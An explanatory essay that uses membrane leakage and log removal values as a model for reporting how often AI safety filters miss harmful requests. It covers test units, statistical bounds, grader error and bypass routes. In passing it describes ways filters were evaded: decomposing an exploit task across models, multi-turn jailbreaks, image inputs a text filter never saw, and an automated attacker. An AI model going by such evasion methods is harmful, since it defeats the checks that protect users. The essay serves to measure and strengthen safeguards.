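# Membrane leakage as a model for reporting how often AI safety filters fail

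## What a membrane's removal rate measures, and what an AI safety filter does

Reverse osmosis purifies water by pumping it through a membrane fine enough to hold back dissolved salt and nearly all viruses and bacteria. Utilities use it to desalinate seawater and to turn wastewater into drinking water. Engineers give the membrane a removal rate, the share of organisms it keeps out, and plan the rest of the plant around the share that gets through.

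Companies that run AI models have a comparable problem with safety filters, which are classifiers or sets of rules that block harmful requests to the model or harmful outputs from it. These filters stop most of what they should but let some through. US water rules have set treatment requirements as removal rates since the late 1980s. Whether a similar rate would suit a safety filter depends on what a removal rate measures, which in turn depends on how anything gets through a membrane.

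### How organisms get through

Some organisms get through reverse osmosis membranes, although going by size none should. The pores are 0.4 to 0.9 nanometres wide, according to *Pathogen Crediting for Reverse Osmosis* (2025), a briefing from the University of Southern California's ReWater Center. Norovirus, one of the smallest viruses in water, averages 27 nanometres, which is thirty times the width of the widest pore. Bacteria are larger still. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Membrane Filtration Guidance Manual* (2005) treats these membranes as having no definable pores. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as a pore, and on either account a virus should not fit.

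The membrane's separating layer is a film of polyamide, a plastic, about 0.2 micrometres thick. It rests on a support layer some 200 times thicker, with a backing material underneath. To make a spiral-wound element, the manufacturer lays two of these sheets back to back with a fabric between them and glues three edges to form an envelope. The open fourth edge fits around a perforated tube. An element 8 inches across holds up to about twenty envelopes, all wound around the same tube with plastic mesh between them.

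Feed water enters at one end and flows along the mesh. Part of it passes through the membrane into the fabric, spirals inward and drains into the central tube as clean water. The rest leaves at the far end with the salt and organisms the membrane held back. A plant typically loads six or seven elements end to end into a pressure vessel, and rubber O-rings seal the joints between their central tubes.

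That creates many edges and joints. The USC ReWater Center lists three ways an element can lose its integrity: damage to the membrane surface, a leaking glue line, or a deteriorated O-ring. In each case, some untreated water gets into the clean water, carrying organisms at the same concentration as the feed. If one millionth of the clean water comes from such a leak, about one organism in a million gets through with it, however fine the membrane is.

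Some leaks are already present when an element leaves the factory. The EPA notes that manufacturers design these elements to remove salt, and a very small leak in a seal barely changes the salt figures, so eliminating every such leak is not their main concern. The manual therefore describes the membranes as "not necessarily absolute barriers". Most flaws have little effect, and according to the ReWater Center, virus removal drops substantially only when the damage is severe, for example when several O-rings are badly damaged or missing. But nobody can predict an assembled element's performance from its pore size, so US rules require a challenge test, in which a laboratory feeds the element a known quantity of organisms (or a substitute for them) and counts what passes through.

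### The log removal value

Percentages are a clumsy way to report the result. Removal of 99.99% and removal of 99.999% look almost the same on the page, yet the first lets through ten times as much. Water engineers therefore use the log removal value, or LRV:

LRV = log₁₀ (amount going in ÷ amount coming out)

If the feed contains a million viruses per litre and the treated water contains 100, the ratio is 10,000 and the LRV is 4. NHMRC's *A3.12 Understanding log₁₀ reductions*, part of Australia's drinking water guidelines, notes that a whole-number LRV equals the number of nines in the percentage of viruses removed.

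| LRV | Share removed | Share that passes | Left from a million organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

*Systematic Review of Microorganism Removal Performance by Physiochemical Water Treatment Technologies* (Burke, Wells and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful source for a measured figure. It covers 165 articles on treatments ranging from sand filters to membranes, and supports the World Health Organization's revision of its drinking water guidelines. The average LRV for viruses and reverse osmosis was 4.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 5.7. This means that about one virus in 79,000 passes, with an interval from one in 10,000 to one in 500,000.

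That average is less certain than its decimal place suggests. It comes from 15 data points in 11 articles, with values ranging from 1.0, where one virus in ten passes, to 7.0, where one in ten million does. The figure for bacteria is similar (4.8, with an interval of 3.5 to 6.0) but comes from only 11 data points, and Burke and colleagues warn that bacteria may have regrown in the treated water before anyone counted them, which would make the membrane look worse than it is.

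The LRV also depends on the test. A laboratory can add a dense stock of viruses to the feed and demonstrate very high removal. A field study relies on the viruses already in the water, which may be far too few to show how much the membrane can remove. Regulators usually credit a working plant with far less than its membranes can achieve, because they count only the removal the operator can prove from day to day.

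Averaging LRVs can also mislead. If two elements carry equal flow and have LRVs of 2 and 6, the average is 4, which implies that one organism in 10,000 gets through. About one in 200 actually reaches the blended water, an LRV of 2.3, because nearly all of them pass through the element with the lower LRV.

### What a safety filter reads, and its two errors

A safety filter is often a second, smaller AI model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller automated systems that detect when someone asks Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, for help with a restricted biology task, or when the model produces a harmful output. When a classifier flags a request or output, the request goes to a less capable model. Other filters block the answer instead.

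Filters differ in what they read. In an earlier Anthropic design, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer without seeing the prompt. The second classifier could therefore miss an answer that looks harmless by itself but is harmful as a reply to a particular question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the prompt and then checks the answer in that context as the model generates it. To save computing power, they then added a first stage, a lightweight classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more computation. In one version, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the main model's internal activations, rather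 than the text, to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar system. Classifiers on the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models can stop an unsafe answer partway through, and other automated systems search many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. Apart from these filters, both companies train the main model to refuse harmful requests, which affects how much harm reaches users when a filter fails.

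A filter can make an error by letting a harmful item through (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false refusal). The miss rate is the fraction of harmful items presented that the filter lets through, and the rejection rate is one minus the miss rate. Most classifiers score each item and block those above a threshold, so the developer can usually reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but this increases false refusals.

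Anthropic has made that trade openly. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, and describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter also blocks. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. It made the cybersecurity filter stricter after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding work. A water engineer would express that blocking rate as an LRV of at least 2, though it applies only to that one technique.

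When a filter blocks a reasonable question, it fails the person who asked it. These false refusals have no close counterpart in a water plant, where a membrane that holds back some clean water wastes pumping energy. They also need to be reported separately from misses, because a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flags 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. Since this is a share of all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless, it is good evidence that the filter seldom gets in the way of ordinary users but no evidence about misses.

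### Miss rate and residual harm rate

The residual harm rate is the number of harmful outputs that reach users divided by the number of all outputs, harmful or not. It sounds similar to the miss rate, but the two can differ by orders of magnitude because they have different denominators.

Suppose a model handles 100,000 requests in a day, giving one output for each, and 200 of the requests are harmful. The filter stops 198 and misses 2, so its miss rate is 1%, which corresponds to an LRV of 2. If the model answers both missed requests harmfully, the residual harm rate is 2 in 100,000, or 0.002%. On another day, 2,000 of the 100,000 requests are harmful, and the same filter misses 20. Its miss rate is still 1%, but if the model again answers every missed request harmfully, the residual harm rate is ten times higher. A company that advertises the 0.002% is therefore mostly reporting how few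 of that day's requests were harmful.

The same distinction applies to water treatment. A membrane with an LRV of 4 leaves one virus per litre if the feed contains 10,000 per litre, and one per hundred litres if the feed contains 100 per litre. The person drinking the water cares about this remaining concentration, which can't be calculated from the membrane's LRV alone.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. This figure covers what the model writes before any filter acts on the output, so it corresponds to a measurement of the feed in a membrane plant. It resembles a residual harm rate only in that its denominator is all turns. An output filter with a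 10% miss rate would reduce it to roughly 0.9 per 100,000, but the filter's actual miss rate can't be inferred from the 8.6.

### Independent misses

Both rates are averages, and an average is easiest to interpret when the misses are independent, meaning that knowing one miss occurred does not change the chance of another. Tosses of separate coins are independent, so ten fair coins all come up heads only about once in 1,024 tries, and ten heads would be a strong reason to suspect the coins.

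Suppose instead that the person tosses one coin and writes the result down ten times. The average number of heads is still five, but the record shows ten heads half the time and ten tails the other half. A run of ten heads is no reason for suspicion, because all ten entries come from the same toss and hold no more information than one.

Organisms at a membrane behave more like separate coin tosses, at least while the membrane's condition stays the same. The size of a leak determines what share of the water passes through it, and which viruses are in that share is close to random. But Burke and colleagues note that virus stocks may clump when a laboratory prepares them, and the viruses in a clump pass or stay behind together, so their outcomes are not independent.

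The danger is much greater with a safety filter, because the wording of a request often causes the miss. A phrasing that gets past the filter once will probably get past it again, and so will a close paraphrase. Ten trials of one prompt may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Unlike viruses, people can also notice what worked and repeat it.

### The comparison, and an example to test it on

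The table sets the parts of the two systems side by side.

| Water plant | AI system | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Feed water | Traffic: everything users send to the model | People write the traffic and can change it in response to the filter |
| Organism | Harmful request | Reasonable people disagree about which requests are harmful |
| Membrane | Safety filter | A membrane separates mainly by size and charge, a filter by a learned estimate of harm |
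| Leaking seal | Unfiltered route | Seals wear out, while an unfiltered route may be part of the design from the start |
| Filtrate (the treated water) | Delivered output | The model turns a request into something new, and may refuse by itself |

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much of the blocking a filter accounts for, gives an example of the row on seals. It tested two text-only filters on material that arrived as images. Each filter blocked none of 100 harmful items, none of 100 harmless items chosen to be hard to classify, and none of 100 ordinary harmless ones. The filters had no image input, so the test software dropped the image before calling them. On text, both could tell harmful items from harmless ones. The harmless items help with the diagnosis because a filter that blocks nothing harmful might just be a poor classifier, but one that gives the same result for all 300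 inputs is probably not receiving them.

The comparison raises the questions of whether a rate is a suitable way to describe a safety filter that everyone involved expects to be imperfect, as it is for a membrane, and what a rate leaves out when misses are not independent.

Filter F, an invented example, illustrates both questions. Its developer gives a protected model 300 harmful prompts, samples ten outputs for each, and finds no misses in the 3,000 results. In use, the service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, 0.5% of which take a route that bypasses the filter.

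The LRV formula divides by zero when nothing gets through. Burke and colleagues had the same problem when studies found no organisms in the treated water. Where they had to calculate the LRV themselves, they entered one organism per millilitre instead of zero, so that any error would understate the removal. Filter F's developer needs a similar rule for the 3,000 clean results, rather than reporting a miss rate of zero. The developer must first decide whether those results count as 3,000 independent trials or closer to 300.

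## Choosing what to count, running the test and bounding the miss rate

Filter F's developer counted answers, which gave 3,000 results. Counting conversations, users or distinct ways of asking would each have given a different miss rate from the same records. Water laboratories rarely have this problem, because an organism is an obvious thing to count.

### How the unit changes the rate

Suppose a company reviews a month of logs and finds that 40 users sent 1,000 harmful requests in 200 conversations, using 50 distinct attack wordings. The filter missed 12 of the requests. Those 12 came from 3 users in 6 conversations and used only 2 of the wordings.

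| Unit | Missed | Total | Miss rate | LRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (one per request) | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 1.9 |
| Conversation | 6 | 200 | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| Reusable attack | 2 | 50 | 4.0% | 1.4 |
| User | 3 | 40 | 7.5% | 1.1 |

All four rates are correct, and the highest is six times the lowest. A company looking for a flattering number would count answers.

The best unit depends on how the harm comes about. Every abusive message does some damage, so for harassment it makes sense to count answers. With weapons instructions, the harm depends on whether someone gets instructions that work. A tenth harmful answer to the same person adds little to the first, which is a reason to count users. Reusable attacks are worth counting because people can pass them on. Developers already do some of the thinking this choice requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes threat modelling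 for biological and chemical misuse, working out who might cause harm and by what steps.

Some attacks fit none of these units well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes ten sessions in which outside testers divided the work of building a software exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. Fable 5.1 never saw the target or the overall objective, and the safeguards blocked any request that mentioned the objective. Four of the sessions still produced a working exploit. In three of them, a weaker model assembled it from generic or educational material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, the weaker model supplied the part that aimed the attack. The filter may have missed nothing if we count individual answers, since each piece looked harmless, yet the testers succeeded in 40% of the sessions. Even that 40% is hard to interpret, because Anthropic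 expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided.

For Filter F, the unit is still the answer, which is the closest match to an organism at a membrane. Its developer should state this unit next to the rate.

### How developers report these rates now

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, are a good example of current practice. They give the share of cases in which the model responded acceptably, with a margin of error. Other companies build on the model through the API. Claude.ai is Anthropic's own chat service, where a system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before the conversation) covers how to handle risky subjects.

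| Test | Unit | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all policy areas | Prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Child safety, single requests | Prompt | 99.90% (± 0.15) | 99.98% (± 0.05) |
| Child safety, longer exchanges | Conversation | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | Prompt | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, longer exchanges | Conversation | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

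Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the results describe the model before any filter acts, as does OpenAI's harassment estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A filter's developer could report results in the same form but would run into the same problems.

Anthropic drew the single-request prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages but does not report how many there were. A reader can try to estimate the number from the margin of error. If the prompts are independent and the margin is for a 95% interval, the number is about 3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin², where p is the score. That gives roughly 3,600 prompts for the API result and 28,000 for Claude.ai. Either the two tests differed greatly in size or Anthropic calculated the margins in some other way, perhaps to allow for repeated answers to the same prompt. Publishing the count would show which,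 as Anthropic does for its new test of influence operations, which has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each.

The margins also stop working near the top of the scale. A child safety score of 99.90% with a margin of 0.15 points has an upper limit of 100.05%, which is impossible. At exactly 100%, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, and Anthropic reports perfect scores with no margin at all. Filter F has this problem because all 3,000 of its results were clean, and other very good filters would have it too.

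The self-harm results show how much the unit can matter. On the API, 0.7% of single requests got an unacceptable answer, compared with 40% of conversations. If each turn carried an independent 0.7% risk, a conversation would need 73 turns to reach a 40% risk, so length alone probably isn't the explanation. Anthropic scored the conversations with a different rubric and had another model play a user who gradually steered them towards harm.

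OpenAI's harassment estimate uses another denominator, all conversation turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has separate evaluations for challenging prompts, for users under 18 and for multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards over several messages. A trial means something different in each of these, so averaging their results with Anthropic's figures would not make sense.

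A rate is difficult to compare with any other, even one from the same company, unless the test version is reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 results, describes Opus 5.5's rate on single harmful requests as slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. Opus 5 scored 96.34% in the Fable 5.1 results, but Anthropic warns there that routine updates to its tests change the scores of older models.

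### The legal challenge test, rule by rule

US drinking water law avoids much of this confusion by prescribing the test. *Microbial toolbox options for meeting Cryptosporidium treatment requirements*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations dating from 2006, sets out how a membrane earns credit for removing Cryptosporidium, a parasite that causes diarrhoea and survives normal chlorination.

The laboratory must test either a full-size module, identical to those in the plant, or a smaller one with the same material and similar construction. For a safety filter, the equivalent would be testing the version in service, with the same threshold, inputs and model behind it. Anthropic's scores from tests run with the production safeguards off would not qualify as a test of those safeguards.

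The laboratory can use the parasite itself or a surrogate that the membrane removes no more efficiently. Any error from using the surrogate should then make the membrane look worse than it is. The EPA's guidance covers three kinds of surrogate: other microorganisms, inert particles and molecular markers. For example, an engineer can choose a particle smaller than the parasite and expect at least as much of it to get through.

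Prompts can't be ranked by size like this. Harmful questions from a public collection may be easier to block than real requests, because the developer may have trained the filter on similar ones. Questions written by specialists may be harder to block than anything most users send. The nearest equivalent to a conservative surrogate is probably a set of requests that got past an earlier version of the filter or a competitor's. Whenever the filter missed a request in service, the developer would still have to check whether the test had included anything as difficult.

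The code also requires the laboratory to count the particles individually, and rules out gross measurements such as turbidity (the cloudiness of the water). An average harm score over thousands of answers has the same weakness, because it might hardly change even if a handful of answers became very dangerous.

The test must take place at the highest flow per unit of membrane area that the manufacturer specifies, and at the highest recovery, the share of feed water that becomes clean water. These are the most demanding conditions within the design limits. If a service lets requests through when its safety filter is slow to respond, the developer should test the filter at peak load. Otherwise, a long conversation is more likely to be the most demanding condition. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed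 a limit it had already set. They reviewed the model, not a filter, but a filter that must judge requests from context could make similar mistakes.

Two further rules limit how good a result can look. The concentration of particles in the feed can be at most 3.16 million times the detection limit, the smallest concentration that the laboratory could have found in the filtered water. And if the laboratory finds nothing, it must enter the detection limit in the LRV formula instead of zero. With a detection limit of one particle per litre, the feed can contain at most 3.16 million per litre, and a clean result counts as one per litre getting through. The best possible result is therefore:

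log₁₀(3,160,000) = 6.5

Without the cap, a laboratory could demonstrate ever higher removal by adding more particles. The number of trials limits what a prompt test can demonstrate, because the smallest miss rate it can detect is one miss in all the trials run. For Filter F, that is 1 in 3,000, or 3.5 log.

If the laboratory tests fewer than 20 modules, the published figure for the product line is the lowest result among them. With 20 or more, it is the 10th percentile, which for 29 modules is the third lowest result. A buyer can therefore expect most modules to do better than the published figure.

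This rule needs adapting because modules vary in manufacture, while every copy of Filter F is the same software, so testing 20 copies would be pointless. A filter's performance varies between subjects and languages, so the counterpart of the lowest module is the worst subject or language. Anthropic's overall 94.67% is an average across 16 policy areas. Its child safety result on single requests was 99.90%, so other areas must have scored well below that, and Anthropic names illegal substances as the main reason that Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5. For someone asking about drugs, the relevant rate is the one for drugs, not the average. Under the membrane rule, Anthropic would publish the worst area's score.

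Modules that skip the challenge test must still pass a cheaper, non-destructive test, with a pass mark set by the challenge test. A filter's operator could likewise run a short, fixed set of prompts on each server before it takes traffic. This would give little information about the miss rate, but it should catch a server running the wrong version, or a text filter that never receives the images it should check.

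If the manufacturer modifies a membrane in a way that could change how much it removes, the laboratory must test it again. AI companies modify filters often. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A miss rate measured in July would still have been out of date, even for virology, because the classifier had changed.

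Changing the main model can have the same effect. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But a filter like Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe needs a new challenge test with each new model, because the activations it reads differ between models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 results, so a strict rule could require several full tests a year.

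### Laboratory results and field conditions

A well-run challenge test can still overstate how well a filter works in use. The Code of Federal Regulations explicitly allows for this with bag and cartridge filters, which are simpler devices than membrane modules. The state regulator subtracts one log from the laboratory result for a single filter, as if ten times as many organisms would get through in the field. The laboratory must also test each filter when it is new, about half clogged and fully clogged, and use the worst of the three results.

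The code makes no such deduction for membranes, probably because operators normally have to check them for leaks every day, while it requires no similar check for bag filters. A safety filter without routine checks in service is more like a bag filter. The same deduction would lower Filter F's 3.5 log to 2.5, and the code would then cap it at 2, the limit for a single bag filter.

Anthropic's results show a gap of about the same size. The same model gave harmful answers to 5.33% of prompts through the API and 0.47% on Claude.ai, an elevenfold difference that Anthropic attributes to the system prompt. A developer who tested a filter on one service and quoted the result for another could easily be wrong by a full log. OpenAI's replay of past conversations comes closer to field conditions, although the users in those conversations were responding to the previous model.

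### From no misses to an upper bound

Filter F's developer has seen no misses in 3,000 trials and now needs to turn that result into a bound on the miss rate. Suppose the filter's true miss rate is p and the trials are independent. Each trial avoids a miss with probability 1 − p, so all n trials avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A run of 3,000 trials would have no misses about 74% of the time if the miss rate were 0.01%, but practically never if it were 1%.

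The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

For Filter F, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, which is an LRV of 3.0. A filter with a higher miss rate would show at least one miss in a test like this at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that Filter F's true miss rate is below 0.1%.

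The water convention counts a clean result as one detection, which gives a lower miss rate of 1 in 3,000, or 0.033% (3.5 log). But a filter with that miss rate would produce a clean test 37% of the time, so the developer can't rule out a higher true rate. The two methods always differ by about half a log, because log₁₀(3) is 0.48.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound | LRV from the bound | LRV counting one detection |
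|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 1% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The bound is the better choice for a safety filter. In the membrane test, the rules on surrogates, flow and the lowest module all lower the result, partly offsetting the optimism of counting one detection. Few AI tests have equivalents of all three rules.

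The bound also helps interpret published results that show no failures. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, and obtained useful information for none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3% for the harmful queries and about 6% for the dual-use ones. Each query is counted once, by whether the attacker ever obtained useful information, which is a stricter test than a single attempt.

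When a test finds misses, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one miss and 6.3 for two, so a single miss in 3,000 would raise Filter F's bound from 0.1% to 0.16%. If a developer retrains the filter on the prompt it missed and runs the same 300 prompts again, the formula doesn't apply to the new result, because the filter has been trained on one of the test prompts. The developer needs new prompts for the retest.

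Breaking the results down by policy area weakens the bound considerably. If Filter F's 300 prompts covered 16 policy areas equally, each area would have about 19. With one answer counted per prompt, no misses in 19 trials gives an upper bound of 15%. Publishing a rate for the worst area, as the membrane rule would require, therefore takes a much larger test than publishing an average.

All these bounds depend on the trials being independent, which ten answers to the same prompt probably aren't. They also apply only to requests that resemble the test prompts.

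### Why testing can't show very low rates

A developer would need about 3 million trials without a miss to show that a filter misses fewer than one harmful request in a million. If there were one miss, the developer would need 4.7 million trials.

Engineers met the same limit in aircraft software, where a common target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that statistical methods cannot avoid this problem. Models that predict reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix faults also need far too much testing to show that software meets the target.

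Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They concluded that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, and then watches it run for a time without failing, should give it only about even odds of running that long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, Filter F's clean test gives it about even odds of stopping all of the next 3,000 harmful requests. It receives more than three times that many in a day.

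AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, which is that a trial takes seconds and a company can run thousands at once. The computing cost of 3 million trials is therefore manageable. It is much harder to find 3 million harmful requests that differ enough to count as independent. At five minutes each, writing them would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. A model could generate them much faster, but many would probably be variations on a smaller number of ideas.

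If people write or check each prompt individually, a bound of 3 log is realistic and 4 log is possible for a large company. Claims far beyond that need another kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how the filter works. Membrane engineers can cite pore size, but a classifier with learned criteria for harm has no equally simple property to cite.

### Correcting for the grader

The calculations so far assume that someone can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one without error. Developers often use an AI model as the grader, because reading thousands of answers is slow and unpleasant for people. The grader sometimes flags a harmless answer (a false positive) or overlooks a harmful one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it catches.

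The observed rate combines both errors:

observed = sensitivity × true + false-positive rate × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a different filter is tested on 3,000 answers, and the grader flags 15 of them (0.5%) as harmful. If the grader's false-positive rate is 0.4% and its sensitivity is 80%, the true rate is 0.001 ÷ 0.796, or about 0.13%. About 12 of the flagged answers were false alarms and 3 were harmful. The grader probably overlooked one more harmful answer.

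A small error in the estimated false-positive rate changes the corrected figure considerably. If the false-positive rate were 0.3% instead of 0.4%, the true rate would be 0.25%, and if it were 0.5%, the true rate would be zero. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.4% to within 0.1 points, a developer would have to run the grader on about 15,000 answers that people had confirmed to be harmless. It is much easier to have people read the 15 flagged answers and discard the false alarms. This doesn't find the harmful answers that the grader missed, so the developer still has to divide by the grader's sensitivity.

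Reviewers may disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic describes its grading of single harmful requests as deliberately conservative. In one case Fable 5.1 refused to give a dose for an injection and then explained in detail how to make injecting safer. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but contained some procedural detail. A public health worker might count these as good answers. The formula can't resolve that disagreement, so the developer has to define harm before measuring how often the grader gets it wrong.

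Grading errors matter more when the miss rate is very low. In a test of 3 million answers, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce about 12,000 false alarms, and people would have to find the few real misses among them.

A test that finds no failures also needs correcting. If Filter F's grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, the 3,000 trials count as only 2,400, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or 2.9 log. The count of zero also needs explaining, because a grader with a 0.4% false-positive rate should flag about 12 of 3,000 harmless answers and has about a six-in-a-million chance of flagging none. Either Filter F's grader has a lower false-positive rate, or people reviewed its flags and cleared them, or it wasn't working. The developer can check whether it works by mixing in a few hundred answers that people have already judged harmful and counting how many the grader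 catches. This would also give a measured sensitivity to replace the assumed 80%.

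## Finding routes around the filter and checking it in service

All 3,000 of Filter F's test results came from requests that reached the filter. In use, 0.5% of harmful requests take a route around it, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed that route. Water engineers call this a bypass, and a small one can matter more than anything the challenge test measures.

### How a bypass limits the removal rate

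Let b be the share of harmful items that bypass the barrier, and p the share of the rest that get through it. Everything in b reaches the clean side. Of the remaining 1 − b, a share p does too. Adding the two gives:

total passage = b + (1 − b)p

Suppose an undamaged membrane lets through one organism in a million, an LRV of 6, while one organism in a thousand leaks around it. Total passage is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 0.001. The system's LRV is therefore 3, and it would still be 3 even if the membrane itself let nothing through.

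For Filter F, b is 0.5%, and the upper bound on p is 0.1% if the 3,000 trials were independent. Total passage could then be as high as 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001, or 0.6%. That is an LRV of 2.2, down from the 3.0 that the challenge test supported. The bypass accounts for about five sixths of the total, so it should also be the first thing the developer works on:

| Version of Filter F | Bypass | Miss rate | Total passage | LRV |
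|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.60% | 2.2 |
| Filter ten times better | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.51% | 2.3 |
| Perfect filter | 0.5% | 0% | 0.50% | 2.3 |
| Bypass halved | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 2.5 |
| Bypass cut to a tenth | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.15% | 2.8 |

A developer could spend a year retraining the classifier and gain less than 0.1 log, whereas halving the bypass would gain more than perfecting the classifier.

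### Leakage past an intact seal

Water can bypass a membrane even when nothing is damaged. Fujioka, Hoang and colleagues (2018), in *Integrity of reverse osmosis membrane for removing bacteria*, tested three reverse osmosis elements in a pilot plant, using microscopic fluorescent beads in place of bacteria. Removal ranged from 3.1 to 5.0 log, so the worst element let through about 80 times as many beads as the best. They then bonded the O-ring seal between the feed water and the clean water to stop water leaking past it. Removal of the beads rose by 0.2 to 0.4 log. In the same comparison with real bacteria in reclaimed water, removal rose by 0.5 log.

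A gain of 0.5 log means that passage fell to 10^(−0.5), or 32%, of its earlier level, so about two thirds of the bacteria that got through had leaked past the seal, even though it was intact. The same calculation puts the seal's share of the beads at 37% to 60%, so the surrogate understated the problem. These shares come from only three elements in one pilot plant and may not hold elsewhere. Still, an engineer who saw the original figures and looked for a finer membrane would have been addressing the smaller part of the leakage.

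### Direct integrity tests

Operators check installed membranes for leaks with a direct integrity test. This is a physical test of a membrane unit, a group of modules that operators can shut off from the rest of the plant. US rules don't specify the method, but they set standards for what it must be able to detect.

The most common method is the pressure decay test. The operator drains the water from one side of the wet membrane, pressurises that side with air, shuts off the air supply and watches the pressure for five to ten minutes. Water held in the pores blocks the air except where a hole is wide enough for the air to push the water out, and narrower holes need more pressure.

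The resolution of the test is the size of the smallest hole that affects the result. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a resolution of 3 micrometres or less, because a hole of that size could let the smallest Cryptosporidium through. Under cautious assumptions, the EPA calculates that a test pressure of 14.5 psi (about one atmosphere) above any water pressure on the other side is enough to meet this requirement.

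Sensitivity is a separate property: the highest LRV that the test can reliably verify. For pressure tests, the formula is:

LRV = log₁₀(Qp ÷ (VCF × Qbreach))

Qp is the flow of clean water from the whole unit, and Qbreach is the flow through the smallest leak that the test can reliably measure. VCF, the volumetric concentration factor, is the concentration of particles on the feed side of the membrane divided by their concentration in the incoming water. The formula assumes that no organisms pass through intact membrane and that water going through a leak keeps all its organisms. It is the bypass equation with p set to zero.

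The EPA works through an example for a hollow-fibre unit, a coarser kind of membrane than reverse osmosis, that produces 1,200 gallons (about 4,540 litres) of water a minute. The smallest pressure loss the operator can reliably measure is 0.10 psi a minute, which corresponds to a leak of about 0.09 litres a minute. In this design, particles do not build up in the water on the feed side, so the VCF is 1. The flow of clean water is about 49,000 times the flow through the leak, giving a sensitivity of 4.7 log. In the unit's most recent test, the pressure fell by 0.13 psi a minute while the plant was running at a lower flow, which verified 4.5 log. The state requires only 3 log from this unit, so the pressure could fall by as much as 4.9 psi a minute before the operator had to shut it down.

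In other designs, water flows along the membrane and carries the rejected particles with it, and the VCF is typically between 4 and 20. A VCF of 10 would reduce the sensitivity in the example from 4.7 log to 3.7 log, because the same leak would carry ten times as many organisms.

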